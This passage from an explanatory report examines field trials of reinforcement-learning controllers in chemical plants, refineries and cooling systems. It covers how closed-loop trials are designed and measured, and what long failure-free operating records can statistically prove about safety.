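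The plant, in Yokkaichi, belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The column uses both waste heat and steam for heating. Operators had to hold the liquid at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible, although rain and changes in air temperature kept disturbing the process. PID loops and more advanced conventional control had not managed this, so the operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

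The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a simulator of the column and used it to train a policy with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method that Yokogawa had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The method needs few learning trials, about 30 according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president.

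The team then checked the policy on past records and live data. On past records, they checked whether the control was stable and what the policy did when problems occurred (Yokogawa, 2022). On live data, they also checked whether the product met its specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). According to Control Global, the team went back to training if it could not explain the policy's behaviour or if the energy benefit was unclear.

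For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The team also planned how staff would respond if the program malfunctioned, and kept the existing interlocks and alarms.

The Japanese government's Liaison Council of Three Ministries addressed the same problem in its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which require stronger evidence when a wrong output could do more harm. The council's companion document, *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), includes the JSR and Yokogawa project among its cases. Its assessments consider whether a person could prevent the harm from a wrong output, and the rating can change when nobody has to confirm the output first. Closing the loop removes this confirmation. A plant owner told the council that,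 without enough evidence of reliability, the company would leave only non-critical facilities to AI.

### Thirty-five days, then four years

The policy took control of the two valves on 17 January 2022 and ran for 35 days (840 hours), until the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance on 21 February. At their old pace, the operators would have adjusted each valve about 3,360 times in that period. Control Global reports that the product never missed its specification and that nobody took over manually. Yokogawa was slightly more guarded at the time, announcing that "basically, no human intervention was required".

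The absence of takeovers is weaker evidence than it seems. The companies had agreed that the trial would succeed only if the policy alone controlled the column for at least 30 days, so a takeover could have made the trial fail. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an employee at the plant recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the program, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The program stayed on and the product was good, so stopping it would probably have been unnecessary. But a count of zero takeovers leaves out the times when an operator wanted one. A log of these calls, with the readings at the time, would have been useful safety data.

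After the shutdown, a policy that Yokogawa had revised with plant data to make it more stable went into service in April 2022. It ran for about a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the plant formally adopted it in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. This figure covers the steam formerly used to hold the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total consumption.

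The companies' accounts of the revision conflict. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by staff of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, describes the 35-day run and then reports that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining. Perhaps these statements refer to a later shutdown, or the team adjusted the policy without training it again. If the April 2022 version was substantially different, the 840-hour run is evidence about the earlier version.

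By 2026, the system had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns. An ENEOS Materials manager quoted by Control Global reported no "model-related problems", which does not rule out problems with sensors, valves or communications. The plant may have changed the policy again, because staff told Yokogawa that they were building a new model to hold the level within about 2 per cent of its target instead of 5. They planned to return to the existing model if the new one did not work.

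The companies have published the length of the first run, its product quality and the fact that it had no takeovers. They have also described the safeguards, which include rule-based limits on the policy's actions and a way for operators to switch it off. Their accounts do not include the number of interlock trips or alarms, even for the first 35 days, or how often the limits overrode the policy. For the later years, they also omit the number of takeovers and the total hours under the policy's control.

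These missing figures could change how the record looks. The published statements are consistent with the limits never having had to act in four years, which would suggest that the policy handles the column well. They are also consistent with the limits having corrected the policy every day, in which case the record would mainly show that the limits work.

### Other plants with long operation

ENEOS Corporation, another company in the same group, extended its trials in a similar way at its Kawasaki refinery, working with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. Their program first ran a butadiene extraction unit for two consecutive days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). Preferred Networks (2023) reports that the program has run the unit continuously since January 2023.

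A year later, the partners moved on to a crude oil distillation unit, where continuous operation started in January 2024 (ENEOS, 2024). That unit has 24 key operating factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both systems as being in regular operation. By December 2026, they could have run for almost four years on one unit and almost three on the other, minus any time when the units were stopped for maintenance or operators had switched the program off.

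Yokogawa has since applied FKDPP to a more hazardous process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned policies together control the removal of acid gases, which can include toxic hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) describes a handover in three phases, each adding sections of the unit until the policies controlled its core process. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power. Manual interventions fell significantly, but operators evidently still make some. Yokogawa does not report the number of interventions or the hours of operation, and a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

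Researchers tend to report running time more precisely, but their trials are shorter. Zhan and colleagues report over 2,000 hours for their data-centre controller, and the 2026 trial in the Madrid house lasted just under two weeks. Many papers include no running time in a plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found few cases that met its criterion for production use, because many papers described as "real-world" give results only from simulators or past data.

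## How is a closed-loop trial designed, and what can it measure?

The energy use of a learned controller running a plant in closed loop means little without a comparison to what the old controller would have used in the same hours. Nobody can observe that amount, because a facility cannot run both controllers on the same equipment at the same time. Trial designs differ in what they use as a substitute.

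| Design | Source of the comparison | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same plant in earlier months | Changes in weather, load, equipment or staff |
| Matched periods | Hours from both periods with similar weather or load | Differences that nobody measured |
| Switchback | The same plant, with the controllers alternating, often daily | Effects that carry over from one controller's turn into the next |
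| Side by side | Neighbouring units or rooms at the same time | Heat or air moving between them |
| Simulated baseline | A model of the plant under the old controller | Errors in the model |

### Before and after

The traditional way to measure energy savings is to meter a building for about a year before a change and a year after it. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Because the weather differs between the two years, an analyst fits a model of energy use to the first year, predicts what the old equipment would have used in the second year's weather, and subtracts the measured consumption from that prediction. The saving needs an uncertainty estimate because it depends partly on the model.

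The model corrects only for the factors it includes. If it omits occupancy and a tenant moves out in the second year, the resulting drop in energy use will be wrongly attributed to the new controller. Analysts can instead compare individual hours with similar conditions, as Zhan and colleagues did when they matched their two 14-day runs by server load. A pump repair between the runs would still distort the result.

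The result of a trial depends as much on the quality of the old controller as on that of the new one. Engineers who prepare a plant for a learned controller often find faulty sensors and badly chosen setpoints. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) recommends fixing these before the comparison starts, because otherwise the savings attributed to the new controller will include those that simple repairs would have achieved.

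### Side-by-side tests and simulated baselines

Running the two controllers in neighbouring rooms gives them the same weather, but the rooms exchange heat. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulated five cold days in a two-zone building in Indiana. An advanced controller ran one zone, a quarter of the floor area, and mostly kept it cooler than the old controller had. Heating that zone cost $8.34 instead of $10.17, an apparent saving of 18 per cent. But heat flowed in from the other zone, which the old controller still ran, and holding the temperature there cost another $1.21. The whole building therefore saved only 62 cents, about a third of the apparent amount.

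For two zones and slowly changing energy prices, they show that

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{12}}{\alpha_{10}}$$

where α₁₂ is how easily heat passes between the zones and α₁₀ how easily it passes from the controlled zone to the outdoors. In the example, these were 90 and 45 watts per degree, so the overestimate was about twice the true saving. A room with no contact with the outdoors has an α₁₀ of zero, and its entire apparent saving is fictitious.

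Neighbouring cooling units in a server room pose the same problem. If one unit does 1 kW less cooling and its neighbour does 1 kW more, their outputs differ by 2 kW although the room needs as much cooling as before. Metering every unit avoids this problem, and Zhan and colleagues did so when their policy controlled only four of the ten units in a room.

A simulated baseline avoids both problems, since a building model can run the old controller in the trial's exact weather. However, *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) warns that even the best building models often mispredict energy use by 15 per cent or more, about as large as the savings researchers want to measure.

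*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) looked for these biases in 206 field tests from 104 papers. The table gives the average energy savings in commercial buildings, weighted by the length of each test.

| Choice | More reliable option | Less reliable option |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measured: 17% (66 tests) | Simulated: 23% (14 tests) |
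| Area under the new controller | Whole building: 13% (26 tests) | Part of it: 27% (40 tests) |
| Length | A week or more: 15% (24 tests) | Under a week: 41% (4 tests) |

Each row excludes most of the tests that used the less reliable option in the rows above it. The comparisons are between different buildings, so other differences between those buildings may contribute to the results. Only the comparison of whole buildings with parts of buildings had enough tests to check for statistical significance, and the difference was significant (p = 0.004).

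Khabbazi and colleagues suggest that short tests overstate savings because buildings store heat. In winter, a new controller can let the walls cool and use the heat they release. When the test ends a few days later, the old controller has to warm the walls again, and the extra energy doesn't count against the new one.

### Switching back and forth

In a switchback trial, engineers switch the whole plant between the two controllers, for example on alternate days, so that both run under nearly the same seasonal conditions and equipment wear. Agricultural researchers used the design in the 1930s and 1940s to compare diets for dairy cows, as Hu and Wager (2022) recount in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*.

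*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random switching on two years of hourly records from 639 buildings. The researchers simulated a change in chilled-water temperature, so they knew the true saving, and chose at random when the change was in force. Random switching typically produced an estimate in 36 weeks, compared with 104 for the before-and-after method, and improved accuracy by a median of 74 per cent. Its estimates were also much closer to the true saving when a building's occupancy changed partway through.

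Choosing the controller at random has an advantage over strict alternation. If a plant switches between two lead chillers every day, alternating controllers daily always pairs the same chiller with the same controller, so the trial partly compares the chillers.

The main weakness of a switchback is carryover. Suppose that after each switch the plant's power use moves exponentially from one controller's usual level towards the other's, with a time constant of one hour. With daily switching, the measured saving is about 92 per cent of the true one. Leaving out the data from the first two hours after each switch raises this to 99 per cent. If the time constant is six hours, as it might be in a heavy building, the measured saving is still less than two-thirds of the true one after leaving out those two hours.

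Hu and Wager show that carryover also increases the amount of data a trial needs. Halving the error of a simple switchback may take eight times as much data, compared with four times if nothing carries over. Discarding the data from a suitable period after each switch brings the increase back close to four times. Their proof assumes that the effects of past actions fade, which is reasonable for water temperature but not for wear. If one controller damages a valve, the other has to work with the damaged valve too, and researchers cannot tell from the energy comparison which controller caused the damage.

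Longer turns reduce the share of discarded data, but they also mean fewer switches, so a hot spell is more likely to fall within one controller's turn. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to the design. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of switchbacks to find out how long effects last. An operator with separate server rooms could also switch controllers on a different schedule in each room, so that both controllers are always running somewhere. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) develops designs that vary the assignment across both units and time in this way.

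### The DeepMind and Trane trials

Luo and colleagues used daily switching at both of their sites. One was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, in the season between warm and cool weather. One ran from 19 July to 1 November 2021, with a pause in August.

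The learned controller and the Sequence of Operations, the old hand-written rules, ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded two hours of data after each handover. They sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each band, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each band. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. The project team had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the saving over untuned rules would probably have been larger.

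Condenser water carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. Part of the saving came from cooling this water further than the old rules did, which used more power in the towers but less in the chillers. The trial counted both effects because it metered the whole plant.

Sorting by load has a possible drawback, because a controller can influence the load, which is the amount of cooling that the plant delivers. If the learned controller let a building warm slightly overnight, the old controller would have to remove that heat the next day. Those hours would then fall into a higher load band, and the comparison would not attribute the extra heat to the learned controller. Luo and colleagues report that occupants were as comfortable as before, which suggests that the effect was small.

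The controller saved the most in cool weather at low load. On hot days with a heavy load, the machines run close to capacity, which leaves the controller few choices. The average saving therefore depends on the weather during the trial. If a controller saves 15 per cent in cool hours and 5 per cent in hot ones, it saves 11 per cent on average in a trial where 60 per cent of the hours are cool, but only 6 per cent in a summer where 10 per cent are. Hu and Wager make the same point about switchback trials in general, noting that a trial in December measures the effect for that December and that applying the result to July takes further assumptions.

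The cumulative saving also rose during the trial. The researchers suggest three causes: the model was learning from more data, they were fixing software faults, and the weather was getting cooler. Because all three happened together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent are averages for a program that was changing while it ran. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* accepts the trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but classes them as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting deployment.

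### Guaranteed and predicted limits

The 59 constraints on actions applied to the twelve values the program issued, and the program could always meet them. At one site, for example, each chiller's water setpoint had to stay between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C).

The 24 constraints on measurements concerned what the plant would do next. The supply water might have to stay below 45 °F (7.2 °C), for example. Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained from different starting points, predicted the highest or lowest value that each constrained measurement would reach over the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit *u*, the program kept an action only if

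$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is the standard deviation of their predictions, and α was set to 1. If the average prediction is 44.7 °F and σ is 0.2, the sum is 44.9 and the action passes. If σ is 0.5, the sum is 45.2 and the program discards it.

This margin is useful, but σ measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how wrong they are. All ten networks were trained on the same data, so in unfamiliar conditions their predictions may be similar but wrong. Even if σ were the true standard deviation of a normally distributed error, an action that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six.

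Luo and colleagues found that the learned controller met the measurement constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. The old controller's violations helped them find limits that were too tight. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and some combinations left the learned controller with no permitted action. The team also saw the old controller take useful actions that the constraints denied to the new one, and worked with Trane to relax those constraints. If the team had counted only the learned controller's violations, it could have blamed the controller for faults in the list of limits. If the limits change during a trial, analysts need to score both controllers against the same version.

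Handbacks to the old controller also complicate the comparison. They happened automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and an operator had to switch it on again. If analysts credit the hours after a handback to the old controller, the learned controller's results leave out the conditions it could not handle. Analysts can avoid this by also reporting results according to which controller was scheduled each day.

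### What the trials could not test separately

In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. Luo and colleagues added many components to their basic method but reported no ablations. Each ablation would have required running two versions of the program long enough to test both in a similar range of weather, while heat exchangers fouled, sensors drifted and engineers changed the software that carried out the commands.

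The researchers also left the chillers' starting order out of the trial because it acted so much more slowly than the other settings. The plant could change this order only every few weeks, and the chillers' running hours had to balance out over several weeks. Daily switching could not have measured the order's effect either, since each change would have lasted through many handovers.

A hand-written rule set the number of chillers to run, because a chiller was not allowed to start and stop more than once every two hours and the model's horizon was only 15 minutes. The measured savings therefore came from learned and hand-written control combined.

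The researchers could not try every new version on the plant, so they wrote unit tests for the model. Each test starts from a recorded moment, changes one action and keeps everything else the same. It then compares the change in the model's prediction with the change that engineers expect from experience and past data. For example, at a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling), two chillers use more power than one, but at 800 tons they use less. Early models, whose predictions depended little on the actions, failed these tests.

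The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

$$\text{score} = \operatorname*{mean}_{r}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{d}\ \frac{|\text{predicted}_{d,r}-\text{expected}_{d,r}|}{\text{norm}_r}\right]$$

Here *r* is a relationship, *d* is a recorded moment, and norm_*r* puts the relationships on a common scale. This score became the main criterion for installing a new model. To improve it, the researchers cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50, even though this sometimes increased ordinary prediction error. The model learned some relationships, such as the effect of the condenser pumps on energy use, only after the researchers stopped training it on the old controller's records, which were about ten times as numerous as the new controller's.

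Tests like these take little effort and could run before every update of a learned controller. They check only relationships that engineers already know, so a model can pass them all and still be wrong about an unusual combination of settings.

### Thousands of readings, few independent observations

A plant that records data every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, or 25,920 in 90 days. They provide fewer independent pieces of evidence about the controllers than that, because each reading is usually close to the one before it. If the plant draws 560 kW at noon on a hot day, it will draw about 560 kW at 12:05, whichever controller is running.

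Statisticians call this autocorrelation. If each reading has correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades at a steady rate as the gap grows, the average of *n* readings is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. Dropping two hours after each handover leaves 264 readings a day. With ρ at 0.98, they are worth about 2.7 independent readings.

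Analysts can avoid estimating ρ by treating each day as one observation. Suppose two controllers alternate daily for 90 days. Each day under the old controller forms a pair with the next day under the learned one, which gives 45 differences in average power. The old controller averages 500 kW, the mean difference is 50 kW in favour of the learned controller, and the differences have a standard deviation of 90 kW. The standard error is

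$$\frac{90}{\sqrt{45}} = 13.4 \text{ kW}$$

The 95 per cent interval is then 50 ± 27 kW, so the saving is somewhere between about 5 and 15 per cent.

An analyst who treated every reading as independent would get a very different answer. Each controller has 45 × 264 = 11,880 readings. If these have a standard deviation of 100 kW, the standard error of the difference appears to be

$$100\sqrt{\frac{2}{11{,}880}} = 1.3 \text{ kW}$$

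and the saving appears to lie between 9.5 and 10.5 per cent. That interval is about ten times too narrow.

Recording data every minute would hardly help, because the extra readings would add little new information. A longer trial helps, but halving the width of the interval would take 360 days. Explaining more of the daily variation is often quicker. Many of the pairs in the example compare a working day with a weekend day. If adjusting for weather and day of the week cut the standard deviation to 45 kW, the interval would halve without any extra plant time. If a hot spell still affects several pairs in a row, analysts should average over longer blocks, such as fortnights.

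Few trials report this uncertainty. Only 9 per cent of the papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed gave a confidence interval for their savings, and Luo and colleagues gave none. If the chiller plants varied as much from day to day as the plant in this example, the difference between 9 and 13 per cent could easily be due to chance.

### How much field evidence exists

Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and reinforcement learning for heating and cooling buildings, of which 4 per cent described field tests. Only 16 papers reported field tests of reinforcement learning. Of the 198 tests with a known length, 82 lasted less than a week, 59 lasted a month or more, and the longest lasted a year.

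A review of 104 field papers judged that 71 per cent used methods that could make their savings estimates unreliable. The remaining tests had measured baselines, covered all or most of a building and lasted at least a week. On average, they saved 15 per cent of energy in commercial buildings and 22 per cent in homes, though individual results ranged from a slight loss to 60 per cent. Most of them tested model predictive control (MPC), so these averages are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. Only 13 of the 104 papers reported what the controllers cost to install or maintain, or discussed related difficulties.

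Other reviews also find few field tests. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 11 per cent of reinforcement learning studies on building control had tested a controller in a real building. For data centres, Kahil, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Reinforcement learning for data center energy efficiency optimization* and named the lack of real-time validation as a main gap. Ullah and colleagues found that 18 of 28 studies used only simulation, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent interval for this share runs from 46 to 82 per cent. Their count also leaves out unpublished industrial trials, which may be numerous.

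### Average savings and rare violations

Even a well-designed switchback measures safety much less precisely than energy use. Every hour of operation adds to the estimate of average power, but serious breaches are rare, so a trial may record few or none. Suppose a trial alternates the two controllers daily for 90 days, so that each runs for 45. Suppose also that the learned controller causes a serious breach once in 100 days of operation on average, and the old controller once in 1,000. If breaches occur independently, the learned controller has a 64 per cent chance of finishing the trial without one, and the old controller 96 per cent. About three in five such trials would record no breach under either controller, even though the learned one causes them ten times as often.

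Compliance rates can hide breaches. A half-hour breach takes up six of the learned controller's 12,960 readings, so with one such breach the compliance rate would still be 99.95 per cent. To judge safety, readers need the number of separate breaches, how far each went past the limit and how long it lasted. The count should include breaches in the two hours after each handover, even if the energy analysis leaves those hours out, because switching controllers can itself disturb the plant.

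Rare conditions are also hard to divide evenly between the controllers. If a chiller fails once during the trial, the failure tests only the controller running at the time. Engineers can stage some faults under both controllers, but usually only mild ones.

Daily switching can also hide slow faults, as short shifts did in the tank example. The biased policy needs 25 hours to reach the 70 per cent limit, so a 24-hour turn would end at 69.2 per cent, and the old controller would then bring the level back down. A plot of the level would show the daily climb, but there would be no violations to count, even after 45 such turns.

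## What does a long period without failure prove?

A 90-day trial will often record no serious breach under either controller, so evidence about rare failures has to come from longer operation. A short calculation gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose failures occur independently, at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-rT}$$

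This chance falls to 5 per cent when *rT* reaches ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After *T* hours without a failure, an analyst can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that

$$r < \frac{3}{T}$$

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. If the true rate were 3/*T* or higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 per cent. The controller may fail far less often than the limit, and may even have no fault at all, but the hours alone cannot show this. With one failure in the record, the limit rises to 4.7/*T*, and with two it rises to 6.3/*T*.

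The limit applies to whatever the trial counted as a failure, such as air above 25 °C. The same limit applies to worse events that also did not happen, such as a server fire. Engineers may have good reasons to expect a fire to be much rarer than warm air, but those reasons come from knowledge of the equipment, not from the absence of failures in the trial.

### What the field records support

The table applies the formula to the longest records described earlier.

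| Record | Hours without a reported failure | Failure rate not excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First run on the ENEOS Materials column, 35 days | 840 | one per 280 hours (12 days) |
| Server rooms in China | 2,000 | one per 667 hours (28 days) |
| Four years of continuous running | 35,040 | one per 11,680 hours (1.3 years) |

The last row is the most that the later ENEOS record could support, because maintenance shutdowns reduced the actual hours.

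These limits are loose. A controller that fails once a month on average has a 32 per cent chance of completing 35 days, the length of the first ENEOS trial, without a failure. Whether that matters depends on the kind of failure. An operator might accept a cold aisle running slightly warm once a month, but would not accept a reactor exceeding its pressure limit that often.

### The hours behind a safety integrity level

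IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher grade is ten times stricter. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) lists the number of failure-free hours that would support each grade. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a table from an annex to the standard, in which the required hours are ten times higher.

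| Grade | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% confidence (Ladkin) | The same in years | Hours in the standard's annex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 | 3 billion |

Both columns use the same formula. Ladkin's hours show that the rate is below the upper end of the band, which is enough to qualify for the grade, while the annex's hours show that it is below the lower end.

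Operators do not normally ask a cooling controller to meet a SIL, because other equipment performs the safety functions. For scale, though, four years of continuous running is about 12 per cent of the time needed for the lowest SIL by the more lenient calculation.

For functions that act only when called on, the analyst counts demands instead of hours. Thirty successes without a failure support a failure probability below one in ten, and 300 support one below one in a hundred. Counting demands is often more informative for a learned controller, because much of the danger lies in particular events. Suppose a controller has coped with all three chiller failures it has faced. If its probability of failing in such an event is *p*, the chance of three successes is (1 − *p*)³, which is 5 per cent when *p* is 0.63. The record therefore does not exclude a controller that mishandles nearly two in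 three chiller failures, even if years of normal operation separated the three events.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center published the best-known case against proving very high reliability by testing, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems such as flight controls, with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, or one failure in 10 billion hours. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to about 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to about 114 years.

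They also examined whether engineers could avoid this problem by repairing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first repair and the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

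Few industrial controllers need such a low failure rate. Butler and Finelli class failure rates above one in 1,000 hours as low reliability, and rates between that and one in 10 million hours as moderate. The 2,000 hours without failure in the server rooms cannot rule out low reliability, but four years without failure would support a claim at the less demanding end of the moderate range. Field records are therefore still useful, though the operating time required grows quickly as the claim becomes stricter.

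Slow systems are partly an exception. If a system receives *K* inputs per hour, one test takes a time *R*, and the failure probability over a mission of *t* hours must not exceed *P*, the expected test time is

$$D = \frac{R\,K\,t}{P}$$

With ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second per test, this gives the 1.14 million years again. With one input an hour and equally fast tests, the testing time falls to 32 years, with one a day to 1.3 years, and with one a month to 16 days. Butler and Finelli warn that these figures are optimistic, because a slow system usually does more computing per input and the testers also have to work out whether each answer was right.

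A controller that acts every five minutes makes 12 decisions an hour, or 3.6 million in the 300,000 hours needed for SIL 1. That takes 34 years in the plant. A simulator that could compute and check each step in a tenth of a second would finish in 100 hours. The Frontier digital twin is slower, taking nine minutes to simulate a day, but it could cover the same period in 78 days, or in about eight with ten copies running in parallel.

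Even in simulation, the tests have to run as long sequences. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, every input is a separate trial, but the biased policy in the tank example would pass millions of separate trials because its error does harm only when it accumulates.

### When the formula applies

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that a long operating history rarely meets the conditions behind the mathematics used to judge software from it. The mathematics requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones, every failure to have been detected and recorded, and each run to be independent of earlier ones, with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin and Littlewood report that some developers want to "put in the numbers" from such a history and declare their software good for a certain safety integrity level (SIL).

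Critics doubt that failure rates make sense for software, because a program doesn't wear out, and inputs that make it fail once will make it fail every time. Daniels and Tudor point out that the aviation standard DO-178C offers no guidance on the usual methods for predicting software reliability, because its writers lacked confidence in the results. Ladkin and Littlewood accept that software fails systematically, but they treat the arrival of the inputs that trigger the fault as random. This is a reasonable way to think about a learned controller, whose inputs depend on weather, load and ageing equipment, but it means that past operation is a guide to future reliability only if those inputs keep arriving as they did before.

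#### The same inputs as before

Ladkin and Littlewood use "the same distribution" to mean an identical distribution, not just a similar one. They describe a program whose developers had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured the assessors that it had none. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Operation without jamming would not have revealed the dependence, however long it lasted. A learned controller can have similar hidden dependencies, because its developers did not choose which patterns in the data it would rely on.

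By this condition, the 35-day run on the distillation column is evidence only about January and February. The server-room trial includes runs in spring, summer and autumn, but among the runs with all units under the policy, the ones Zhan and colleagues report in detail took place in October and November. The controller with four years in regular service comes much closer to meeting the condition, because it has been through every season several times.

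A fault can stay hidden through four years of operation, as an example from Daniels and Tudor shows. Suppose a program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and it fails the next day. Strictly speaking, this does not contradict the formula's rate, since one failure in four years is less than one in 1.3 years. But the failure had a fixed date, so its probability was zero for four years and then one. If a company had installed the program at 50 sites, all 50 would have failed on the same day.

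#### Every failure detected

If a log records only half the failures, at random, then 2,000 hours without a recorded failure provide as much evidence as 1,000 hours with a complete log. The formula becomes *r* < 3/(*dT*), where *d* is the share of failures that the log records. In practice *d* is unknown and may differ between kinds of failure. A temperature record with one reading every five minutes can miss a two-minute peak, and a hot spot between two sensors leaves no trace. Safeguards can also hide a controller's errors by correcting them before any limit is broken.

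Operator takeovers are even harder to count, as the operators' phone calls during the first ENEOS run showed. When an operator steps in, the log records what happened afterwards, but not what the controller would have done. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty for a monitor that can stop a vehicle's planned move. If the vehicle brakes and nothing happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary, so analysts have to use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

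They also show that a complete log can still be too coarse. Their monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a real danger, and some logs count failures without recording which kind occurred. Even if analysts make cautious assumptions to allow for this, their conclusions can still be dangerously optimistic. A plant log that records only "limit exceeded" could cause a similar problem.

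#### Independent runs and a constant rate

The tank also shows that the formula can mislead when the chance of failure depends on the time since the last reset. The biased policy ran for 45 daily turns without a breach, a total of 1,080 hours, so the formula would put its failure rate below one per 360 hours. But the policy fails after 25 hours whenever nobody interrupts it, and each turn lasted only 24, so the 45 turns are not equivalent to one 1,080-hour run. Daniels and Tudor similarly point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each provides no assurance about the second hour.

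Ladkin and Littlewood allow some programs with a memory. A function that detects a rapid rise in temperature has to store recent readings, but it can still qualify if it depends only on a short sequence of them and then starts afresh. Many policies also use only recent readings, but the state of the plant depends on a much longer history, because walls stay warm, pipes foul and tank levels change slowly. Analysts can partly deal with this by treating each run between two resets as one trial, but they then have far fewer trials than hours of operation.

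*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "seriously misplaced confidence".

#### Revised policies and pooled rooms

Daniels and Tudor argue that any change to the software resets the count of failure-free hours to zero, unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier hours. Applied strictly, this rule makes some records much shorter. Luo and colleagues retrained their controller every day, so each version ran for at most 24 hours, too few to rule out one failure every eight hours. The 840 hours at the ENEOS plant count toward the policy that Yokogawa revised before April 2022. Zhan and colleagues report in detail 79 hours of server-room runs with all units, enough to rule out only a failure rate above one per 26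 hours.

The strict rule is too harsh when versions differ little, but counting all the hours as if nothing had changed overstates the evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which a constant failure rate might still be a fair first approximation. If a separate safety subsystem that does not learn catches most errors, the failure rate of the whole system may stay nearly the same while the learned part changes. The record is then evidence about the combined system, but only weak evidence about either version of the policy alone.

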